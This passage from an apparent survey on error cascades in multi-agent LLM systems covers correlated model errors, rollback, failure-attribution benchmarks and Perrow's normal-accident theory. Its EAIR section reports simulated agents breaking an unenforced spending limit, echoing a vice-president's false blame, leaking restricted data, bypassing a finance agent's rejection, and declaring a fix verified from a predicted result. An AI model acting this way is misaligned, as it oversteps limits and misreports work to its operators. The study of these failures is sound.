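Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other, compared with 33% and 13% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. These figures measure how often wrong votes go to the same answer, not how often models get the same question wrong.

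Such agreement can make a vote less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to tell which. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a small gain, from 86.3% to 86.7%, among 17 models that answered questions about images, but on some questions related models outvoted the best model's correct answer.

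Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models had predicted about 2.1%. No vote among the 67 models could have scored above 94.8%, because a vote can only select an answer that some model gave.

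*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, August 2026) attributes most joint failure to difficult questions. Across 395 models and 27,842 questions, a measure of how much more often models failed together than chance would predict had a median of 0.498. After adjusting for each question's difficulty, the median correlation was −0.018, or practically zero. In a new test of ten models, a small positive correlation of 0.068 remained.

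This result deserves less weight than the size of the dataset suggests. Zinner published it on the website Future Shock with "Beacon Bot" as co-author, and the released files aren't enough to recalculate everything from the raw answers. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had enough data to compare. The method also estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so it would count a weakness shared by all the models as difficulty.

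Even if Zinner is right, voting would be no more reliable, as the last column of the table above illustrates. Knight and Leveson likewise argued that, once a system is running, it doesn't matter why its programs fail on the same input. But the cause does matter when choosing a remedy. If a question is hard for every model, adding models from other companies will help less than adding a better tool or source.

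But in Zinner's tests, replacing the model did more to keep failures from coinciding than replacing the source of evidence did, contrary to the study's own prediction. The tests therefore don't show that using different sources is always the better choice. In another test, contradictory instructions made joint failure 4.3 times as common. A vote gives little protection when every voter receives the same bad prompt.

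### Limiting what a faulty component can reach

Voters need to be isolated from one another, or one voter's error can spread to the rest. MAKER's agents never saw each other's votes. Each received only the strategy, the previous move and the position of the disks, so an agent's confused reasoning could not mislead the next one. An agent could pass on only its move and the resulting position, and only if they won the vote.

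Separate contexts may also force agents to read the same material several times, and agents lose caveats that don't fit into the handoff. Isolation can't contain a wrong result that passes through the permitted channel. The extraction stage in the company report could have worked in complete isolation and still handed over the incorrect figure of €48.2 billion.

Limited permissions restrict what an agent can do with a wrong result. In the supply-chain example, the procurement agent ordered material for 105,000 units instead of 10,500. If it had needed a person's approval for anything above 20,000 units, the forecast would still have been wrong, but the order would have waited. A misreading of 15,000 would still have gone through, and legitimate orders above the limit would also have been delayed.

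A circuit breaker isolates a component that keeps failing. It normally passes calls through and counts failures. After, say, five failures in a row, it rejects further calls immediately. Some minutes later, it lets one trial call through and resumes normal service if that call succeeds.

Suppose an agent is checking 1,000 suppliers while a court's website is down. If each search makes three attempts and each attempt waits 30 seconds, the agent wastes 25 hours. With a circuit breaker, it wastes a few minutes, plus an occasional trial call. The orchestrator must still record the skipped searches as "did not run". A breaker can also cause false alarms by retaining a record of old failures, as Maat's did.

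An ordinary circuit breaker reacts only to visible failures, so it does not trip when a component promptly returns wrong answers. Comparing the outputs of two components can reveal some of these errors. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 used two programs on separate processors to control its wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected after a set delay, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to land. A railway system in Gothenburg turned its signals red when the outputs of its two programs differed.

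These systems didn't need to determine which program was wrong, but they did need a safe way to stop. A payment agent usually has one because it can hold the payment, but a system that directs ambulances can't simply pause. If both programs make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it.

### Going back to a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the system's state from which work can resume. The Six Sigma Agent saves its task list and accepted answers after each task, so a crash loses at most the work on tasks in progress. Saving more often leaves less work to repeat but takes more time and storage.

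Checkpoints work well after a crash because the time of the fault is obvious, but the latest checkpoint may already contain a silent error. If the writing stage of the company report crashed, restoring the output of the calculation stage would also restore the 40% market share. To undo the error, the system would have to keep older checkpoints, and someone would have to find out when the error began.

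Restoring an agent's memory doesn't reverse the agent's actions outside the system. If an agent orders a laptop and then returns to a checkpoint from before the order, it has no record of the purchase and may order another. If the repeat order carries the same number as the original, the shop can recognise and ignore it.

### Undoing earlier steps

Databases avoid half-finished work with transactions, which either complete in full or leave the data unchanged. The locks they often rely on are impractical for a trip that takes hours to book through several companies, because an airline won't lock its seats while an agent looks for a hotel.

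In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which divides a long job into small transactions, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and pairs each with a compensating action, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, that reverses its effect. If step *j* fails, the system runs *C*ⱼ₋₁, then *C*ⱼ₋₂, and so on back to *C*₁. For example, if an agent has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a train, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

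Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapted this method to language-model agents, which may forget earlier steps in a long conversation. Their system stores three kinds of information outside the model:

- the current data, such as the bookings
- a log of each operation, with the reasons for it and the action that would reverse it
- the dependencies between operations, including the conditions attached to them.

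The dependencies show which steps a failure affects, so the system doesn't have to cancel everything. In one of the paper's examples, a traffic alert disrupts a wedding guest's drive, and the system replans only the errands that depend on the affected parts of the route. Semantic rollback does something similar for conclusions in a shared memory.

Developers must write and test a compensating action for each step, and these actions can fail too. Sagas also let other agents see unfinished work. Another agent might read the hotel booking and reserve a restaurant table nearby before the saga cancels the room. The table then stays booked unless the system has recorded that it depends on the room.

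A saga also needs a signal that something has failed. In the company report, every stage finished normally, so no compensating action would have run.

Compensation often doesn't fully reverse an action. Cancelling a hotel room may incur a fee, and an agent that sells shares it bought by mistake may get less than it paid. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email, publishing a confidential file or deleting the only copy of a document. An agent can send a correction, but the recipient may already have acted on the first email.

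It therefore makes sense to put irreversible actions after every step that might fail, and to require approval for the most serious ones. A mail system can also hold each message in an outbox for ten minutes so that a person or another agent can cancel it. This delays every email and helps only if one of them notices the mistake in that time.

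## Can the component that started a cascade be found afterwards?

Undoing an error, or preventing the next one, requires knowing where it began. Researchers use the term failure attribution for the task of examining the record of a failed run and identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the mistake that caused the run to fail. A person or a program can do this. MAST's failure labels aren't enough for it because they don't show which failure came first.

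### Would the run have succeeded otherwise?

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive step by a counterfactual test. Write *Z*(τ) = 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now replace the wrong action at step *t* with a right one, let the agents carry on from there, and call the new run τₜ. Step *t* is decisive if

*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τₜ) = 0

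If several steps pass this test, the earliest one counts.

Checking whether correcting a single step makes the run succeed sometimes identifies no cause. Suppose the extraction stage in the company report misreads the revenue, and the calculation stage separately turns a loss into a profit. Correcting either mistake alone leaves the other in the report, so the run still fails, and by this test neither mistake caused the failure.

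Sometimes correcting any one of several steps would have prevented the failure. If the review stage should have caught the misread revenue, then either a correct extraction or a proper review would have kept the false page from reaching the investor. The earliest-step rule identifies the extraction stage as the source, but that rule is only a convention. If the reviewer approves everything, naming the reviewer might be more useful to the developer.

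A run can also fail without any wrong action. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) searched 596 failed runs by customer-service agents for the first database change that made the goal impossible to reach. They found one in only 66 runs. In the rest, the agent typically stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible.

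### The first dataset

Zhang and colleagues' Who&When dataset contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 agent teams. Of these logs, 126 come from teams that software assembled for a particular task, and they average about 9 steps. The other 58 come from a hand-built team and average about 52 steps. People labelled each log with the agent responsible for the failure, the decisive step and an explanation.

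The researchers compared three ways of having a language model find the mistake:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the model reads one more step at a time and stops when it thinks the decisive mistake has occurred.
- Binary search: the model chooses the half of the log that contains the mistake, then divides that half again, and so on.

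The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step. Binary search, for example, can fail because a single wrong choice permanently excludes the right step. Searching a log of 52 steps takes about six choices, and if each is right 80% of the time, all six are right only 26% of the time.

Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the step, partly because there are fewer agents than steps. The short logs have 3.6 agents on average and the long ones 5.7, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). In its tests on the long logs, GPT-4o named the right agent 59.8% of the time and the right step 6.9% of the time. It usually named the right agent but the wrong step, which is of little help to a developer deciding what to change.

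### Reading, tracing and training

Qi and colleagues survey methods that take roughly four approaches, and many combine them. Developers can have a model read the log, use a program to trace which steps depended on which, train a model specially for the task, or change a step and run the system again.

A model's success at finding the decisive step depends heavily on how it is asked to read the log. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reran ten earlier methods and compared them with their own. Claude Sonnet 5.5 located the step in 2 of the 58 long logs when simply asked to find the mistake. It located the step in 17 with a prompt called A2P, which asks the model to suggest a cause, propose a minimal correction and predict whether the run would then have succeeded.

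Tracing reduces the amount the model has to read. Luo and colleagues' method, CoLFA, starts from the final result and works backwards. It follows handoffs between agents, along with distinctive numbers, names and quotations that recur in different steps. It ignores items that were already in the task or that appear in more than about a quarter of the log. The model then gets the selected steps in detail and an outline of the rest. Giving it every step in detail made it less accurate and more expensive.

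*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that narrowing the candidate steps helps. On one set of realistic logs, filtering raised the accuracy of two existing methods from 4.2% to 17.7% and from 9.4% to 22.9%. But a filter can discard the decisive step, and then no model can find it.

Training a model to locate the mistake that caused a failure requires many labelled examples, which take a lot of work to produce by hand. *AgenTracer* (2025) produced labels automatically by inserting faults into successful runs and correcting steps in failed ones. Its 8-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%. Feedback from the model also improved the performance of existing agent teams by 4.8% to 14.2%, which is more useful evidence than a score for locating mistakes.

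A model may also hold information that it doesn't put into its answer. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal state of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. On the short logs, the classifier found the decisive step 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. They conclude that the model had information that it didn't output. But the classifier was trained on labelled logs, so it may partly have learned where the decisive step tends to be, which the prompted model had no chance to learn.

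### How accurate are the methods of 2026?

These are some of the best recent results on Who&When. RAFFLES is a method that examines suspicious steps over several rounds:

| Model and method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, all at once | 67.5% | 39.7% | 62.1% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, RAFFLES | 65.1% | 47.6% | 62.1% | 36.2% |
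| Claude Sonnet 5.5, CoLFA | 71.4% | 52.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, CoLFA | 68.3% | 54.8% | 62.1% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct prompt | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, direct prompt | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The first four rows come from Luo and colleagues and the last two from Zheng and colleagues. The percentages in the last two rows are consistent with a test on only 63 short and 28 long logs. With 28 long logs, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by a single log in finding the step. The best methods now find the decisive step in about half of the short logs and a little over a third of the long ones. *ReCast* (2026), which trains its own representation of each step, reached 45.4% on short logs and 33.3% on long ones, so special training no longer has a clear advantage over a strong general model.

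Luo and colleagues also gave the models the correct answer to each Who&When task, which a developer investigating a real failure may not have. They withheld the answers on LongRCA, a newer set of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash did best on that set, identifying the exact labelled step in 23.6% of runs. It came within five steps 36.2% of the time and missed by 35 steps on average. It used about 22,000 tokens per run, a tenth of what RAFFLES needed for slightly lower accuracy.

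Artificial failures can be much easier to trace. *Who&When Pro*, a successor from 2026, has 12,326 failed runs. Its makers replayed a successful run exactly up to some point and then inserted a failure, so they know where each failure started. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the single-agent runs because models already identify the cause in nearly all of them. Inserted mistakes tend to be more regular than natural ones, as Qi and colleagues warn, so a high score on them doesn't show that a method would work on a company's own logs.

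The labels for natural failures have a different weakness, which is that people often disagree about which steps contributed. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three people marked the steps they thought had contributed to each failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three people and 56.1% by just one. A method can therefore name a defensible step and still be scored as wrong if the dataset lists only one correct answer.

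Labels can also make a method look better than it is. In the runs that Naagarajan and Streif examined, always naming the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time, because annotators had to label a step even when an agent gave up. On failures where they could confirm a decisive step, this rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how much a method outperforms the best rule that doesn't read the log.

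### Changing one step and running it again

Replay can test a diagnosis without relying on anyone's label. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), by Canale and Soulis, a model reads a failed run, chooses a step and supplies one replacement action. The program restores the exact state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times. It also replays the agent's original action five times, because an agent may succeed on a second try by luck. The score is

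repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

If the agent succeeds four times out of five with the new action and once with the old one, the diagnosis scores 60 points.

The tasks took place in a simulated online shop, where an agent might pay compensation under an outdated policy. On 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the highest average score of 13 models, at 51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. There were five failures that no model could repair. The test covered agents working alone, and restoring the state of a team that has sent emails or read changing web pages would be much harder.

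Canale and Soulis point out that a repair can succeed even if it is made after the earliest cause. An agent that misread a policy at step 10 may still do the right thing if it rereads the policy at step 40. *CausalFlow* (2026), which also changes steps one at a time, found that in many failed runs, one to three steps each determined the outcome.

Some failed runs have no sharp turning point. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimated how the chance of success changed during 47 failed runs by coding agents. It collapsed at one step in some runs and declined gradually in others. Two attempts at the same bug in Django, a web framework, showed one pattern each. Their estimated chances of success were only 7% and 5% at the start, so the difficulty of the task explains more of the failure than any later step does.

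If a replay doesn't reproduce the original conditions, a different outcome may not be due to the changed step. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) therefore proposes that researchers publish a measure of how faithful the replay was, and compare live runs with restored runs in which they changed nothing.

### Dividing responsibility among many actions

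When several mistakes interact, the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its players, can divide responsibility among them. In a failed run, each mistake's share is how much correcting it improves the outcome, averaged over every possible order of correcting the mistakes.

In the report with a misread revenue and a loss turned into a profit, nothing improves until someone corrects both mistakes, in either order, so each mistake gets half the responsibility. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tested this way of dividing responsibility on artificial runs with two interacting steps. It recovered nearly equal shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and almost nothing for a third.

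The shares don't tell a developer whether the run needs one repair or two, though. Two mistakes get half each if both had to be corrected, but also if correcting either one would have been enough.

Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, use the Shapley value for outcomes such as a market crash, to which many agents contribute a little. They simulated an economy, a financial market and a social network. For each action *a*, they calculated

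φ(*a*) = Σ *w* × [*v*(*S* with *a*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* is a set of the other actions, and *v*(*S*) is the risk when only the actions in *S* happen as recorded and experts' safe alternatives replace the rest. The weights *w* average over all orders in which the actions could be added. Adding up φ by time, agent or type of behaviour shows when the risk built up, which agents contributed most and through what behaviour.

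Four agents acting over five steps take 20 actions, which can be grouped into more than a million possible sets. Tang and colleagues found that 1,000 random samples gave almost the same result as the full calculation. In the simulated economy, most of the risk had built up within about the first fifth to half of the run, depending on the model. In the social network, it appeared just before the event. A few agents usually accounted for much of the risk.

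The method can assign too little responsibility to the error that started a cascade, because it replays the recorded actions even if the messages that prompted them have changed. If one trader's false rumour led ten others to sell, removing the rumour would leave the ten sales in place. *ReplayRCA*, by contrast, lets the agent react to the change.

### What the system has to record

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a logging system that works with different agent frameworks. The system records when the application and each agent start and finish, every model call and tool use, and measurements such as duration and tokens used. When a run looks abnormal, another agent reads the log and looks for the first agent responsible.

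Missing detail limits what any such investigator can find. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) provides a benchmark of failures with full execution traces, and according to Zheng and colleagues it shows that complete traces can make attribution substantially more accurate. In the company report, an investigator would need at least this:

| What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The full input and instructions of every model call | Did the extraction stage receive the heading "in thousands of euros"? |
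| Raw tool results and copies of source documents | Did the search stage fetch the right accounts? |
| The sender, recipient and version of every handoff | Which later stages used the figure of €48.2 billion? |
| The model version and its settings | Can the developer run the stage again under the same conditions? |
| The saved state before each stage | Where can a replay start? |
| What each check compared, even if it passed | Did the reviewer ever see the accounts? |

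With these records, the developer can work back from "dominant supplier". The writing stage received an incorrect market share of 40%, and the calculation stage received an incorrect revenue figure of €48.2 billion. The extraction stage received the correct table with its heading, so it was the first stage to turn correct input into wrong output. The record of handoffs links the 40% to the €48.2 billion, which a text search would not do.

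If the log held only the messages between stages and no copy of the accounts, €48.2 billion would first appear in the extraction stage's output, and the developer couldn't rule out that the search stage had fetched a faulty document.

The developer can then rerun the extraction stage on the same input. If it misreads the unit in five out of five runs, the instructions probably need to mention units. If it misreads the unit in only one of the five, the original mistake was partly chance, and a check on the output may help more than new instructions. As described earlier, correcting the figure and restarting from the calculation stage produces a correct report, so the extraction stage also passes the counterfactual test.

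The best place for a repair may still be outside the component that started the cascade. The limit on revenue per employee described earlier would stop this error and similar errors caused by a faulty document or a different extraction model.

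## Are such accidents inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems?

The remedies described so far assume that developers can foresee a kind of fault, or at least find it afterwards. In the 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. The book grew out of a study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* gives a shorter version of the argument.

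### Perrow's two dimensions

The argument begins with the fact that anything in a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures and operators. Designers add backups and alarms, which handle most single failures. But occasionally several small failures interact in a way nobody anticipated, and the safeguards don't cover the combination.

A rough calculation makes this plausible. Suppose a plant has 100 parts, and each is out of order on 1% of days, independently of the others. Any given four parts are all out of order on the same day about once in 100 million days. But there are 3.9 million such groups of four, so at least four parts are out of order on almost 2% of days, or about once every eight weeks. Most of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can test all 3.9 million in advance.

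Perrow argues that two properties of a system determine how dangerous such combinations are. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways designers and operators did not foresee. Its signs include feedback loops, parts that serve several functions, and instruments that give only indirect information. A chemical plant that reuses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one is complex in this sense, whereas an assembly line is linear because a failure in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

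The second property is tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, steps can't wait, their order is fixed, only one method works, and the only spare parts or people are those that the designers planned for. Combining the two properties gives a grid:

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | Dams | Nuclear plants |
| Loosely coupled | Most manufacturing | Universities |

When a dam fails, the cause is usually easy to understand, but nobody can stop the water. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it has time to find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. In the top right cell, operators lack both the understanding and the time to contain a failure. Perrow expected "system accidents" there, in which several failures interact unexpectedly. He called them "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. Accidents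 in which a component simply fails are far more common, and Perrow considered them preventable.

The accident at Three Mile Island combined four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could have handled any one of them easily, but together the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. As they had been trained to do, the operators cut back the emergency water supply, which made things worse. Over half of the reactor core melted, and Perrow credits the insight of someone who arrived two hours later with saving the rest.

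Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, also held that extra safeguards can create new kinds of accident, because each safeguard is one more part that can interact with the others. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives an example. Engineers had installed zirconium in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an additional safety feature. In 1966, a piece of it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

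Perrow concluded that society should abandon some potentially catastrophic systems and shrink or redesign others. But a system accident isn't necessarily a catastrophe. Perrow cites a US government count of 17 chemical releases at American plants in 20 years that could have been as serious as the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands. The other necessary conditions, such as the wrong wind direction and a population nearby, didn't come together in any of the 17.

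### Organisations that seemed to prove Perrow wrong

The main reply came from a group of researchers who, Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, began working together at Berkeley in the mid-1980s. They looked for organisations that ran hazardous technology with very few accidents. Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, a summary of a 1991 paper by La Porte and Consolini, names US air traffic control, the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and a Californian utility's electricity grid. The researchers considered these systems complex and tightly coupled, yet much more reliable than organisation theory predicted.

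Some researchers attributed the safety record of what they called high-reliability organisations, including aircraft carriers, to habits such as putting safety first, learning from near misses, keeping spare capacity, and letting junior staff act in an emergency. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Long experience can't be the whole explanation, because Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found that carriers performed well even though their crews were young and half of their officers left every year.

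In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two theories against formerly classified records of accidents and close calls with American nuclear weapons. According to Perrow, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate because competing interests within the military had made training less effective and kept people from learning from accidents. Perrow was not a neutral judge, and the records could also support high-reliability theory, since none of the incidents ended in a nuclear explosion.

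Dulac and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the organisations in the Berkeley research were neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits what passes between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. The researchers visited aircraft carriers in peacetime, when the ships could delay or divert their aircraft. If this slack is what made these systems safe, their record supports Perrow's theory.

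The dispute shows how hard the theory is to test. The two sides disagree about whether air traffic control is tightly or loosely coupled, and Perrow's own article lists air transport among the systems the theory covers while noting that better rules have loosened its coupling. A long safe period can't refute the theory either, because it predicts that accidents are inevitable but rare. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents, that its ill-defined concepts make even that category unclear, and that it is wrong in some crucial respects. Perrow's article supports the first point, since it classes Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as avoidable mistakes. But it also mentions a study by Wolf and Berniker that was able to measure complexity and coupling in chemical plants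 and supported the theory.

### Accidents as a failure of control

Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's two dimensions but not his pessimism. They point out that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which adds complexity. Engineers can instead reduce complexity by removing a hazard, simplifying a design or separating its parts.

They favour an approach developed by Nancy Leveson, one of the paper's three authors, which treats safety as a set of constraints, such as "two aircraft must never come closer than the minimum separation". A person or device must enforce each constraint, and needs accurate information about the system's current state to do so. An accident happens when this enforcement is inadequate, whether or not any part has failed.

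One example is the Canadian town of Walkerton, where contaminated water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The government had earlier closed its water-testing laboratory, and the private laboratories that replaced it had no duty to report bacteria to the ministry. The officials responsible for safe water therefore no longer received the information they needed, a change that investigators would miss if they looked only for a broken part.

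### Where agent systems belong on the grid

The company-report pipeline described earlier has five stages and one route through them. A mesh in which every agent can message the others and write to a shared memory looks very different on Perrow's list of features:

| Feature | Five-stage pipeline | Mesh with shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loops | None, unless the reviewer sends work back | An agent's own claim can return to it from others |
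| Hidden dependencies | Few, because each handoff is known | Many, because any entry can influence any later reader |
| Indirect information | Later stages see figures but not the accounts | Agents read summaries of unknown age and origin |
| Common causes of failure | Stages may share a model | Agents may share a model and also the memory |
| Order of steps | Fixed | Flexible, with several agents acting at once |
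| Time to intervene | Seconds, unless someone adds a pause | Seconds, and a correction must reach every reader |
| Substitutes | Only those the developer provides | Another agent can often take over |

Like a dam in Perrow's classification, the pipeline is linear, and it is tightly coupled if each stage starts as soon as the previous one finishes. The misread revenue was a component failure in Perrow's sense, since one stage introduced an error and the others passed it on. A developer with good records can reconstruct every step.

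The mesh is complex, but how tightly coupled it is depends on what the agents do. Agents that jointly draft a plan for next month are more loosely coupled, like a university, while agents that change live servers are more tightly coupled, like a chemical plant. In the Kubernetes case, which involved live servers, two agents each reported success and left a faulty copy running.

Plain language tightens the coupling between agents because the recipient will accept almost any message, so a bad one rarely stops the work. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) describes a record in which a programming agent reported that it still needed to install a library before it could run a test, and added the output it expected. The planning agent mistook this prediction for a real test result and declared the repair verified. But plain language also gives agents room to improvise, and Perrow counts unplanned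 substitutes as a sign of loose coupling. In the *OrchestraBench* tests, for example, an agent whose calculator had failed did the sum by hand.

Much of the tight coupling in agent systems is a design choice. A reactor core keeps producing heat after operators shut it down, whereas a report can usually wait overnight without harm. To loosen the coupling, a developer could hold each report until a person approves it, let the reviewer open the original accounts, and save each stage's output so that work can restart partway through. These changes can delay the report, and the investor may not want to wait.

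Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give a rule for how often to stop and check. If each step is right with probability at least *p* when the earlier ones were, and a stretch of work between checks should be entirely right with probability at least τ, the longest acceptable stretch is

*L*\* = ln τ / ln *p*, rounded down.

With *p* at 95% and τ at 50%, that is 13 steps. Raising τ to 90% reduces it to 2. The check must also use information from outside the agents' own record, because a correct run and an incorrect one can leave identical records.

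In the mesh, a developer can reduce complexity by letting only one owner write to each part of the memory and by removing links that agents don't need. Removing links can also slow an error's early growth. Version checks and a delay before changes take effect would loosen the coupling. These measures resemble the sectors and separation rules of air traffic control.

Giving one agent control of the whole mesh is less promising. Perrow argued that complex, tightly coupled systems have conflicting needs. Tight coupling requires central decisions, because only those at the top can see the whole system, but complexity requires local ones, because only people close to the work can understand an odd combination of small failures. An orchestrator that sees only summaries lacks the detail to understand such a combination. Human supervisors have a similar difficulty, because the number of actions and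 messages they must follow grows with the number of agents, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out.

### When every part works as designed

Perrow's accidents begin with failures, even if small, but Dulac and colleagues stress that an accident can happen without any failure. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded. The software read the signal as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut down the engines above the surface. The legs and the software both performed correctly, but the designers had not considered how the two would interact.

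Such an accident has no first wrong output to trace or correct, so it isn't an error cascade. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives a simple example in which two agents share a budget of 10 and each checks only its own spending. Each spends 6, which passes its own check, but together they spend 12. More careful checking by each agent can't help, because neither sees the total. The remedy is either a ledger that checks the total before each purchase or a fixed quota for each agent. Quotas are less flexible, since an agent can't use what another has left over.

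The same problem can arise with fairness rules. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) proves that every component of a financial system can pass its own check on every decision while the system as a whole breaks a limit on differences in approval rates. Suppose five stages of a lending process each pass applicants from one region 5% less often than others, and the rules allow a gap of that size at each stage. The region's final approval rate is then 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of everyone else's.

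Reid and colleagues gave a general warning about this in 2025. In their risk analysis, Reid and colleagues wrote that a set of safe agents is not necessarily safe as a set. They identified six ways in which teams can fail:

- one agent's unreliable work spreads to others
- messages get lost or misunderstood
- agents built on similar models fail together
- agents conform instead of checking one another
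- agents make wrong assumptions about what others know or intend
- agents pursue sensible goals of their own that add up to a bad result.

Only the last clearly describes a team in which every member does its job. The analysis covers agents controlled by a single organisation and leaves out how severe failures would be, because that depends on how the agents are used. For Perrow, whether a system was too dangerous to build depended on its worst possible outcome, so the analysis can't settle that question. It recommends testing in stages, from simulation to gradually wider use.

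### Forty-seven departments that overspent

*EAIR* tests the shared-budget problem with language models. Ma and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, simulated a customer service department with five agents handling support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation. Each could give a customer up to $20 without approval, and a sixth agent, in finance, reviewed larger requests. The company's handbook limited the total to $40 per customer per quarter, but no program enforced the limit. A simulated customer opened five tickets in twelve days and asked for compensation each time without mentioning the earlier payments.

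The researchers ran the department six times with each of ten models. The total exceeded $40 in 48 of the 60 runs. In 47 of these, at least two agents had paid and every payment was within the $20 limit. In one run, the first payments of $15, $20 and $5 used up the $40 allowance. The billing agent then read the total and paid another $10, and the service recovery agent read the new total and paid $15.

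Failures by individual agents also contributed to the overspending. In 33 of the 48 runs, the agent that broke the limit already had the earlier total in its context. Only six had searched the company's policies, and only one acknowledged the limit. These agents stayed within their own approval limits but broke a rule they could have looked up. Results also varied by model. The two best models each overspent in two of six runs, while seven others each overspent in at least five.

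The simulated department was designed to tempt its agents to overspend. Looking up past payments took six simulated minutes, most tickets had to be closed within six to ten, and customer satisfaction rose when an agent paid. Agents overspent in this way in 26 of 30 runs with added warnings from managers and in 21 of 30 without them. These rates show that the problem can recur across many models, but they aren't estimates of how often a real department would overspend.

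Ma and colleagues built four other simulated workflows:

| Workflow | What went wrong | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | A reviewer publicly blamed a supplier for an internal fault after a powerful vice-president had done so | 24 of 120 |
| Discount request | The email to the customer misstated whether the discount had been submitted or approved | 38 of 150 |
| Data request | Restricted information reached an employee who had no right to it | 70 of 90 |
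| Contract review | The job went to a reviewer without access to the necessary policy | 149 of 240 |

When an intern made the same claim as the vice-president, only 2 of 120 reviewers repeated it. In the data requests, the specialist agents could have asked what the employee was allowed to see, but none did. No model was the safest in all five workflows, so a company can't avoid these problems simply by picking the right model.

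Many of the errors also stopped before they did harm. In the discount workflow, later agents caught 60 of the 96 cases in which a handoff contained wrong information. In the contract workflow, only 6 of 240 runs went wrong at every step up to the final approval.

### Does a safeguard create the next accident?

In Leveson's terms, the $40 limit was a constraint that nothing enforced. The repair added a shared ledger that checks the customer's total before any payment. In 20 new runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, the department never exceeded the limit. The same model had exceeded it in two of six earlier runs, which is a fairer comparison than the 47 of 60 for all models. If the two-in-six rate is roughly right, the improvement is too large to be luck. After repairs to all five workflows, the original problem recurred in 3 of 100 runs.

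An AI auditor then read the new runs and found other problems in 30 of them, which the researchers checked by hand. In the service department, the finance agent sometimes rejected a request that one agent could not grant, and another agent then granted it on its own authority. The ledger did not stop this because the total stayed under $40. It is unclear whether the ledger made this workaround more likely or just failed to prevent it.

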